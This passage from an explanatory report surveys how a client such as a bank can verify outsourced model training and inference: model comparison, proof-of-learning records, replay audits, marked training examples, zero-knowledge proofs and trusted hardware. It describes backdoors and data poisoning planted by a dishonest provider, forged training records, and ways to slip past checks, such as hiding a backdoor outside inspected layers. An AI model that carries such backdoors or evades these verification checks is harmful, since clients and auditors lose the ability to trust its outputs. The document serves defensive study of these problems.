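Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. When the models' errors are this similar, a majority vote may do no better than the best single model:

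| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison flatters single models a little, because a client has to find out which one is best before it can rely on it.

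Shared data can cause agreement too. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave models from three vendors the same poisoned documents to consult. Their agreement score was 0.96, but they were wrong 99% of the time. If the bank sends the same faulty credit records to three providers, their models may all make the same bad decision even if no provider did anything wrong.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They hoped that independently written versions of a program would fail on different inputs, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that they can fail on the same ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a similar limit for groups of AI models that approve decisions by voting. If one hidden cause can make enough of the models approve the same bad decision, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that cause occurring, however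 many similar models the client adds.

Suppose three providers fine-tune the same base model, which has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. There is then a 2% chance that all three models fail together. If each provider used a different base model with an independent 2% risk, the chance that two or more contained a backdoor would be about 0.12%.

But correlated errors can help the client detect sabotage, because a sabotaged model stands out more when honest models behave alike. A bank that mainly wants to catch a cheating provider therefore benefits from comparing similar models. If it mainly wants correct decisions, models with different training data and base models are more useful, but the bank will have to investigate more disagreements between honest models.

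### The best model can look suspicious

If 130 cars actually pass the junction in the earlier example, the model that predicted 130 was the only good one, but its trust score is still 0.04. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the majority was right for 84.3%. The vote therefore rejected a correct answer from at least one model on about 14% of questions.

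Using one model to grade the others has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong.

Giving better models more weight may help. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) used questions with a false but plausible option. A majority vote chose that option 36.4% of the time and the best single model 33.7%, but a network trained to combine the models' answers chose it 26.1% of the time. Kohli had less success with established weighting methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, even when the methods had access to the right answers.

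A client should therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of sabotage. If the models disagree about traffic an hour from now, the client can wait and count the cars. If one model refuses a loan that another approves, the bank may have to ask an experienced loan officer. If two providers claim to have run the same training on the same data, an auditor can look for the first step at which their records differ.

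### When comparison is worth its price

Human review can cost far more than the extra models. Suppose the bank sends each application to two additional hosted models at 1 cent each, one of them disagrees with the original on 10% of applications, and a loan officer charges $15 to review each disagreement. The comparison costs $1.52 per application, of which $1.50 is for the loan officer. If a bad loan costs the bank $8,000, the comparison pays for itself if it prevents at least one bad loan per 5,300 applications or so. The bank must also be willing to share its applicants' details with two more companies.

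Comparing providers is expensive when each must train a custom model. If Snoogle charges $500,000 for a classifier and its competitors charge the same, buying two more adds $1 million. Spending that much to guard against a provider that skips $40,000 worth of training makes little sense, since a larger held-out test set and payment by results would cost less. It makes more sense when a single sabotaged output could cause a disaster, or when the client would have bought several models anyway.

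Comparing the models on only a random sample of requests saves money and can expose a model that is generally worse than the others, but like a held-out test set, it will probably miss a rare trigger. To catch a backdoor, the bank would do better to compare the models on every large loan application, since borrowers would pay the most to have these approved.

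## Checking a record of the training

Hiring a second provider to train a comparison model roughly doubles the bank's bill. If the bank has told Snoogle exactly how to train the classifier, a cheaper option is for Snoogle to keep a record of the training and for the bank to repeat parts of the training to see whether the record is true.

### Saving weights and repeating segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a record for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking untrusted machines that share a training job. It also suits outsourced training:

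1. The provider trains as usual but saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples it used in each step, fingerprints of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
2. It encrypts the record so that only the client can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The client checks the starting weights. If the provider says they were random, the client tests whether they look random. If they came from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
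4. The client takes a set of saved weights, Wₜ, and repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples and settings. It accepts the segment if its result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, is close enough to the weights that the provider saved:

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

Here d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The check on the starting weights stops a provider from claiming that a finished model was its random starting point. Of two image classifiers tested, one failed the randomness test after about seven training steps and the other after one.

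The client needs the intermediate weights because it can't repeat the whole run and compare the final models. Jia and colleagues tried this with a run of 78,000 steps, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Small rounding differences built up until the two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. The tolerance has to be larger than the error from honest repetition and well below the distance between unrelated models.

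Short segments keep the error small but need more storage. Saving a model with 70 billion weights once per epoch for 200 epochs would take about 28 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Checking can also take a lot of computation. If the provider in the 78,000-step run saved its weights every 100 steps and the client repeated one segment per epoch, the client would redo about a quarter of the training.

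### What spot checks catch

Jia and colleagues have the client repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect forgeries to contain large jumps. A client that picks steps at random instead can calculate its chances. If a fraction f of the steps is false, and a false step always fails when checked, m random checks catch the provider with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

Suppose Snoogle skipped 10% of the steps and invented their results. Thirty checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. If it altered only one step in 10,000, the same 30 checks would have a 0.3% chance. A run of 78,000 steps would then contain about eight altered steps, and the bank would have to repeat nearly a third of the training for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them.

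Spot checks therefore deter laziness much better than sabotage. A lazy provider must skip many steps to save much money, whereas a saboteur may need to alter only a few. If skipping a tenth of the steps saves Snoogle $40,000, a potential loss of $42,000 is enough to deter it. If a rival bank pays Snoogle $200,000 to alter eight steps, the potential loss must be about $67 million to deter it.

Checking whole 100-step segments makes the bank more likely to cover an altered step. If the eight altered steps fall in eight of 780 segments, 30 checks have about a 27% chance of covering at least one. But the bank then has to repeat 3,000 steps instead of 30, and the effect of one altered step may be smaller than the difference the bank has to tolerate over 100 honest steps.

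A saboteur may not need to falsify any step. If Snoogle lists poisoned examples in its record and really trains on them, every repeated segment will match. The bank can catch this by comparing the fingerprints of the recorded examples with its own data file, but if Snoogle assembled the data, the bank has nothing to compare them with.

### Forged records

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a record as valid if every recorded step is within the tolerance of the recomputed one. This condition does not require that anyone performed the training. A provider that trained for half the agreed time could therefore try to invent a longer history for the finished model.

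Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed the checks and took less computation to produce than honest training. Roughly, they invented intermediate weights so close together that the tolerance covered the gaps, and altered the training images slightly to fit. They point out that a client who already knows the dataset can stop this by checking whether anyone has changed it. The bank supplied its own loan data, so this version of the attack shouldn't fool it.

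Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, also found that the attack worked only with long segments and a generous tolerance, both of which the client can refuse. However, they produced other forgeries that took much less computation, worked under many settings and didn't require the original data. They also showed that checking only the largest changes lets a forger choose which segments the client checks. A client can avoid this by picking segments at random after the provider hands over the record.

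Even if the client selects steps at random, it still has to set the tolerance. If it sets the tolerance too low, it will reject honest providers whose chips round differently, and if it sets it too high, a forger can hide false steps among the ordinary rounding errors. Fang and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise enough model of how rounding noise affects training to find the best setting.

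They think better noise models would help, such as ones that consider each step's direction as well as its size. They also suggest making the provider commit to its data, so that it can't invent a dataset afterwards. But proving that forgery must take as much computation as training would require answering open questions about how neural networks learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter tolerance late in training, when honest errors shrink, but admit that a forger could adapt. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making these records robust against attackers as an open problem.

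### Testing what the model remembers

Repeating every segment costs as much as training, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper test that could cover them all. It uses the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For an example x and weights W, they calculate

M(x, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on x),

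where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the provider trained on x during a certain segment, M should jump between the weights saved before that segment and those saved after it. If the provider invented the weights, there should be no jump.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also studied published intermediate versions of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. They found the jump in both families. It was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. Their new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training, because the client only has to run the saved models on about 1% of the examples.

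They also limit the provider's choices. The seed that generates the starting weights and the order of the examples is computed from fingerprints of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number that the provider picks. Changing a single example therefore changes both the starting weights and the order. A forger can't tailor an example to particular weights, because it doesn't know in advance what weights the model will have when it reaches that example. Computing the seed this way should also block the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers, because Snoogle couldn't choose those numbers directly and could only pick from about four billion seeds.

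In the GPT-2 experiments, the memory test detected a record that joined the start of one training run to the end of another, because the later weights showed no trace of the earlier text. It also detected weights that the researchers had made by blending two real sets, and it could tell complete segments from ones where they had left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data.

The test can't detect secretly added text, since the client doesn't know which text to look for. Choi and colleagues simulated such additions by adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or computer code equal to 5% of the segment. Both additions made the weights change by an unusual amount, so the client could tell which segment to repeat, and repeating it confirmed the problem. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors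 or small direct edits to the weights. Like spot checks, the method works better against a provider that does too little than against one that adds something harmful.

It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its training data as it goes, so nobody can fingerprint the data beforehand.

*PoTS* (2025) addresses backdoors more directly by checking the training steps of language models. It reports that examining only the last layer or layers is enough to detect a backdoor. A provider that knew this would have a reason to put its backdoor outside those layers, so the result is better evidence about known backdoors than about ones designed to evade the check.

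### Replaying the training exactly

The client wouldn't need a tolerance for differences if honestly repeating the training always gave identical numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieve this across different types of chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They call their scheme optimistic because the client accepts the model by default, and asks a trusted auditor to repeat the whole training only if the client becomes suspicious.

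Both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between their chips' results. Differences can remain when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example with whole numbers, the provider's chip might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the log whenever its own result is close to the halfway point.

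The researchers tested this by training an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. The auditor's weights matched the provider's exactly for every pair of chips. The provider took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to log far more. The compressed log for the image classifier took at least 91 megabytes per step. At that rate, the full 100 epochs would produce about 7 terabytes of logs for a model of about 92 megabytes.

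Exact results also make fingerprints useful for finding where two runs differ. The provider fingerprints its saved weights, then repeatedly combines neighbouring fingerprints in pairs until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The auditor builds its own tree, and if the top fingerprints match, so do the runs.

If they don't match, the auditor compares the fingerprints for the two halves of the run, picks the first half that differs, splits it in two and repeats the process. If the provider fingerprinted every step of a 78,000-step run, 17 comparisons would find the first disputed step. A judge with little computing power can repeat that step and see who is right. This protects an honest provider too, because an auditor can't just claim that something went wrong. A provider that refuses to reveal a fingerprint fails the audit.

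An honest auditor will notice even one altered step in 10,000, because it repeats every step and requires the results to match exactly. But it will also reproduce any backdoor hidden in the random numbers, so the client still has to control those.

The rounding log gives the provider a new way to influence the model. If the provider knows which chip the auditor will use, it can find the values that the auditor will correct and choose their rounding directions itself. With twenty such values, it could choose among about a million models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the provider couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because every one of those models would still come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later research.

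### Two providers and a referee

Repeating the training to check it takes almost as many chips as doing the job in the first place. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client instead gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee, which can be the client itself, finds out who is wrong. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company building a network of computing power from many untrusted machines.

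The client gets the correct model if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their results. Colluding providers that deliver the same sabotaged model wouldn't cause a dispute.

Verde narrows the dispute faster than repeated halving. Each provider sends, for example, 20 fingerprints from points spread over the run. The referee finds the first that differs, and both providers repeat only the training between that point and the previous fingerprint, sending 20 new fingerprints from it. They continue until a single disputed step remains. In total, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training, or less than 1.1% with 100 fingerprints per round.

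The referee then finds the first operation within that step on which the providers disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. It repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The exact chip emulation by Badash and colleagues, described earlier, might help here, since an ordinary processor is fast enough for one operation but not for a whole training run.

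Verde needs no rounding log because the providers use software called RepOps, which fixes the order of additions on every chip. This makes the computation slower:

| Model | NVIDIA chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
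| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126%, for fine-tuning |

Larger models kept the chips busier and so lost less time, provided the chips had enough memory. With two providers, training the 1-billion-weight Llama on an A100 would take about 3.3 times as much computing as an ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would take far more, at least 10,000 times as much as the original computation.

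The main obstacle to checking large models this way is that RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on a single chip, while providers usually train such models in lower precision on many chips at once. The researchers expect the same approach to work across several chips, but leave that to future work.

### Marked examples for hosted models

None of these methods works for a client that fine-tunes through an interface and never sees the weights, unless the provider lets an auditor see them. vTune, a method from 2024, needs no such access. The client plants marked examples in its training file and looks for their effect in the tuned model.

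Suppose the bank adds some letters containing an odd phrase to its training file and pairs each with a made-up code word as the answer. After the tuning, it sends the model ten new letters with the same phrase. If a model that never saw the marked examples would give the code word at most once in 100 tries, its chance of giving it in three or more of the ten answers would be at most about 1 in 9,000. If the tuned model did so, the bank could be confident that Snoogle had trained on at least some of its file.

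The bank would know much less about how thorough Snoogle had been. A model might learn the code word from one epoch as well as from three, or from half of the marked letters. The bank could put different marks in different parts of the file, which would expose a provider that used only the first half, but not one that used a random half of the whole file. A provider that recognised the marked letters could train on those alone. The bank also couldn't use the marks to detect extra examples that the provider added. In effect, the bank has planted a harmless backdoor, and it has to keep the phrase secret and make sure no real applicant would use it.

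Proofs and audits cover more of the work but need the provider's help. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that a model was tuned from a public base model using a declared procedure and a committed dataset. Jin and colleagues' auditing scheme for tuning services, described earlier, still relies on a tolerance.

### What the client still pays for and holds

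A full replay is a second training run. If an ordinary run costs $500,000, then based on the times that Srivastava and colleagues measured, Snoogle's slower run would cost $600,000 to $700,000, and the bank would pay $650,000 to $850,000 for the auditor's replay, which is more than the cost of an ordinary run.

The bank can reduce the average cost by auditing only some contracts, chosen at random after delivery. With a 10% chance of a full replay, audits cost an average of $65,000 to $85,000 per contract. To deter a provider that could save $40,000 by skipping steps, the loss it faces if caught must then exceed $400,000, so having to refund its fee is enough. For the saboteur with a $200,000 bribe, the loss needed for deterrence falls from $67 million under 30 single-step checks to $2 million. Snoogle still has to keep complete records of every contract, since it can't know which ones the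 bank will audit.

The bank has to keep its own copy of the training data, or at least the data's fingerprints, along with the agreed code, settings and random seed. It also needs the fingerprint of any base model and Snoogle's signed record. If any of these is missing, Snoogle can blame a mismatch on a different version of the data or software.

The auditor needs access to much of this material, including the applicants' personal details and the model's weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. If Snoogle is fine-tuning a closed model, the bank can use only auditors that Snoogle is willing to show the weights to.

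## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Replaying a training run takes a lot of computing, and the auditor usually needs the provider's weights. A cryptographic proof requires extra work from the provider, Snoogle, but lets its client, the bank, check the result in seconds without seeing the weights. Trusted hardware takes less computing than a proof, but the bank has to rely on a chip's signed statement about what the chip ran.

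### One training step as equations

To prove a computation, the provider commits to the data and weights, writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, and produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy all the equations.

A toy loan model multiplies two numbers about an applicant by two weights and adds the results. The weights are 2 and 1, the applicant's numbers are 3 and 4, and the right score is 8. The model predicts 10, which is 2 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step lowers the weights by 0.6 and 0.8, to 1.4 and 0.2.

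To avoid decimals, Snoogle writes the weights and scores in tenths. The step then becomes four equations:

- 3 × 20 + 4 × 10 = 100, the prediction;
- 100 − 80 = 20, the error;
- 10 × (20 − 14) = 3 × 20, the change in the first weight;
- 10 × (10 − 2) = 4 × 20, the change in the second.

Snoogle commits to the old weights, the new weights and the intermediate values. If it skipped the step and left the weights at 20 and 10, the last two equations would fail.

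The bank can check all four equations at once. After Snoogle has committed, the bank multiplies the difference between the two sides of each equation by a separate random number and adds up the results. The total is zero if every equation holds. These systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p, as a clock wraps around at 12, so if any equation is false, the total has only a 1 in p chance of being zero. A typical p is 2⁶¹ − 1, about two billion billion.

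A real training step produces a vast number of such equations. Functions like exponentials and square roots don't reduce to a few multiplications, so the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table that both sides fixed in advance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this method, called a lookup, as one of three building blocks of most proofs about neural networks, along with commitments and the sum-check protocol.

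### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is long sums of products. The sum-check protocol lets a client verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

Suppose Snoogle claims that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. We can label them g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1), and extend g(x,y) to other values of x and y by drawing straight lines through these points.

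1. Snoogle sends the formula h(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1), which is 8 + x. The bank checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 9 = 17. It then picks a random x, say 10, and the claim becomes g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 18.
2. Snoogle sends k(y) = g(10,y), which is 32y − 7. The bank checks that k(0) + k(1) = −7 + 25 = 18. It picks a random y, say 4, and the claim becomes g(10,4) = 121.

The bank now has to check only one value. If Snoogle had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random point the false formula would almost certainly give a false value. Snoogle would then have to defend that value in the next round, and the bank would catch it at the end.

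A bank that knows the weights can calculate the last value itself. Otherwise, Snoogle reveals that value and proves it matches the commitment. In practice, Snoogle computes the "random" choices from a fingerprint of everything it has sent so far, which lets it produce the whole proof without waiting for replies. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the messages with random numbers so they reveal nothing about the weights.

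### Early proofs of inference

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was apparently the first to apply this to neural networks. Its protocol works backwards from the model's output, using sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains. The client checks that claim itself.

On networks with three or four layers for recognising digits and speech, producing the proof added less than 5% to the server's work. For the client, checking the proof was 8 to 80 times faster than running the network. The two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes.

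These figures depend on favourable conditions that later systems gave up. The client had to know the weights, so the proof did not need to keep them secret. The networks could use only additions and multiplications, so squaring replaced the usual activation functions in every layer except the output layer. Ghodsi and colleagues also point out that the protocol checks only whether the server computed the network's answer correctly, so it does not detect the network's own mistakes.

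### VeriML and paying for proven steps

Training is harder to prove because it repeats a large computation thousands of times. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the work by proving only a random sample of steps. It also addresses the problem of when to pay. If the bank needs to see the model to check it before paying, it could take the model and refuse to pay. If the bank pays first, Snoogle could deliver something else.

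The bank first sends Snoogle a random seed, which determines the examples used in each step. After every step, Snoogle computes an identifier for the current weights by multiplying each weight by a random coefficient from the bank, adding up the results and taking a fingerprint of the total. A fingerprint of all the weights would be more secure, because many sets of weights share the same total, but proving that Snoogle had computed it correctly would take much more computation.

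When training ends, Snoogle sends all the identifiers. The bank waits until then to choose which steps Snoogle must prove. Each proof shows that correct training on the right examples turns the weights with one identifier into the weights with the next. Snoogle saves the full weights only occasionally, for example every 50 steps, and recomputes the others when it needs them.

If Snoogle claims 100,000 steps but performs only 70,000, ten proofs give the bank a better than 95% chance of catching it, and 14 raise that to more than 99%. Like the spot checks described earlier, this method is likely to catch a provider that skips a lot of work but will probably miss one that alters only a few steps.

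For a small network that recognises digits, proving one training step took 12 to 17 seconds on a desktop computer, depending on the batch size. Checking the proof took about one second on a laptop. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the method saves a client work when training takes hundreds of steps or more, and that it makes economic sense for the provider when training takes thousands of steps.

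The payment then works like a locked box:

1. Snoogle encrypts the finished model and sends it to the bank with a fingerprint of the key.
2. The bank puts the fee into a contract on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The contract pays whoever publishes a string with that fingerprint.
3. Snoogle publishes the key to collect the fee, and the bank uses it to open the model.

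This prevents the bank from taking the model for free, but the basic version doesn't prove that the encrypted file contains the model from the proven run. Zhao and colleagues assume that a provider that has already done the work gains nothing by delivering a fake. That may be true of a rational provider with no outside income, but a Snoogle paid by a rival bank could train honestly, pass every check and then encrypt a sabotaged model. Zhao and colleagues suggest also proving that the delivered model reaches the claimed accuracy on a small test set, but a backdoored model would pass that test too.

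The scheme also doesn't stop Snoogle from training for longer than necessary, so Zhao and colleagues suggest a bonus for finishing on time.

### Kaizen and proof of a whole run

A provider that has to prove every training step can't hide a few altered ones, but thousands of separate proofs would be unwieldy to store and check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that avoids this problem by having each proof incorporate the one before it.

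The proof for step 500, for example, shows that Snoogle performed step 500 correctly and held a valid proof for step 499. That proof covered step 498 in the same way, and so on back to the start. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which the total size of the proofs grows with the number of training rounds. With Kaizen, the bank checks one proof at the end, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps or the amount of data.

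Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 examples. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds. Producing it took 15 minutes per training step, 24 times faster than with general-purpose methods for combining proofs.

That is still very slow. If the bank trained a model of this size on 50,000 past applications in batches of 16, one epoch would have 3,125 steps, and proving them one after another would take nearly 33 days. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that reduces proving time differently, by combining the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order in which training performed them.

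### Fine-tuning large models

Proofs are more practical when most of the weights stay fixed. In low-rank fine-tuning, the provider leaves a large base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, so it can commit to the base model once and reuse that commitment.

Akgül and colleagues found that proving a step of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for a small add-on and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove. They also combine the proofs of separate steps into a single 4.1-megabyte proof, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds.

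Another system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, according to Xia and colleagues. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the bank's fine-tuning job normally took one hour, proving all of it would take around six weeks on the same hardware.

Xia and colleagues explain that the gap is so large partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate value, and the provider must commit to them all. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values and the related calculations take up about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the prover has to work through the model layer by layer.

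Another kind of certificate takes less computation because it leaves out the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks. Proving a 512-token test took 15.7 seconds for its smallest model, with 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds for its largest, with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. The method is described as a proof of training, but it shows the bank only how good the model is, so Snoogle could have skipped half the agreed work without the proof revealing it.

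### Proofs of a language model's answers

Progress has been fastest for inference. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The figures for both systems come from Anthropic.

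| System | Model | Proving time on one AI chip | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s for one inference | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 s per 1,000 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
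| Sable, by Solberg (2026), in *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |

Proving a model's output still takes far more computing time than producing it. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much chip time as a widely used program for running the model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. However, his baseline is his own software, which processes long prompts about 2.7 times more slowly than a standard 8-bit system, so his ratio understates the gap from ordinary service.

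The financial cost of proofs may be tolerable. Solberg puts a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If Snoogle had to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it must prove, the bank could demand proofs for a random 30, at a cost of about $2. As with spot checks of training steps, this would very probably expose a provider that had cheated on a tenth of its answers.

A bigger obstacle is that these systems don't prove what a normal service computes. Because chips round differently, ordinary inference has no single exact result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which the provider then has to serve. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test with 192 stored replies that the model had produced with normal arithmetic. None of them matched the whole-number model's preferred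 token at every position, although all came from the right model.

Using whole numbers also reduces accuracy somewhat. In Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token first as the 16-bit model in 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A client that accepts such a model gets a proof that it received exactly the model the provider offered, but that model is slightly worse than the original.

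FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and doesn't check random sampling. Solberg notes that it would also accept as complete a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens and covers the whole reply, including where it stops. Unlike FlashProve, though, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the weights, so for now Sable suits openly published models.

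*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much lighter method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of an inference, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The client checks a 3.4-megabyte proof in about 12 milliseconds. The method is fast because it examines only a small part of the computation, so it is closer to a spot check than to the proofs in the table.

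### What a trusted chip signs

A trusted execution environment avoids nearly all of this extra computation. The provider runs ordinary software inside a protected part of its machine, and the hardware keeps the provider's staff from reading or changing it. On AI servers, the protected part usually spans the main processor, which encrypts the memory of a sealed virtual machine, and an AI chip with a similar protected mode, such as NVIDIA's H100. The two exchange data over an encrypted link.

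When the sealed machine starts, the hardware computes fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware and software it loads. The client sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns an attestation containing the measurements, some security settings and the client's number. The processor signs the attestation with a secret key whose public counterpart the chip maker has certified. The AI chip also signs its own statement.

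The bank then checks that:

- the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates;
- the random number is the one it sent, so that Snoogle can't reuse an old attestation;
- the firmware is up to date and debugging is off, since a debugging mode may let the operator look inside;
- the measurements match those of the software it expects.

The measurements often don't include the model, because software usually loads a 140-gigabyte file after the machine has started. To show which weights it used, that software must compute their fingerprint and either refuse to continue if it is wrong or add it to the signed statement. The bank therefore has to know what the software does. It can read the source code and build the program itself to check that the measurement matches, or rely on an auditor who has done so.

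Snoogle could also set up one honest machine to produce attestations and answer the bank's requests from another. To prevent this, the sealed software creates a key pair and includes the public key in the attestation. If the bank encrypts its requests with that key, only the attested machine can read them.

The bank checks training in much the same way. The software records fingerprints of the data, settings, random seed and finished weights, and the bank compares the fingerprint of the weights with that of the model it receives.

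### Speed and trust

Published tests of language models on the H100 have generally found that its protected mode slows them by less than 10%, mostly because data has to be encrypted on its way to and from the chip. Small models that move a lot of data relative to their computation slow down more. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues objected that the protected areas then available were too small for large training jobs, but that objection is much weaker now that AI chips have protected modes too.

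In return, an attestation requires the client to trust more people than a proof does, since a proof depends on mathematical assumptions and the program that checks it. The client has to trust the chip makers, who could certify false keys or leave flaws in their designs, and whoever wrote or reviewed the sealed software.

Trusted hardware also depends on the machine's physical security, which is a problem when the suspected provider controls the building. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can use inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from trusted execution environments or forge attestations. Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. A reseller that rents machines in a large cloud company's data centre would struggle to carry out such an attack. A provider with its own data centre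 could do so more easily, although it would take a larger risk than a provider that only edits a configuration file.

Proof systems can also contain mistakes. Anthropic and its collaborators verified FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the working software all match, according to Help Net Security. Infobae reports that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

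### What clients can buy

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already rent out attested, protected virtual machines with H100 chips, on which a client can run its own training or inference. The cloud company supplies only the hardware, so the client has to bring the code and the expertise. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Phala, sell access to openly published models that run in trusted execution environments, with attestations that customers can check.

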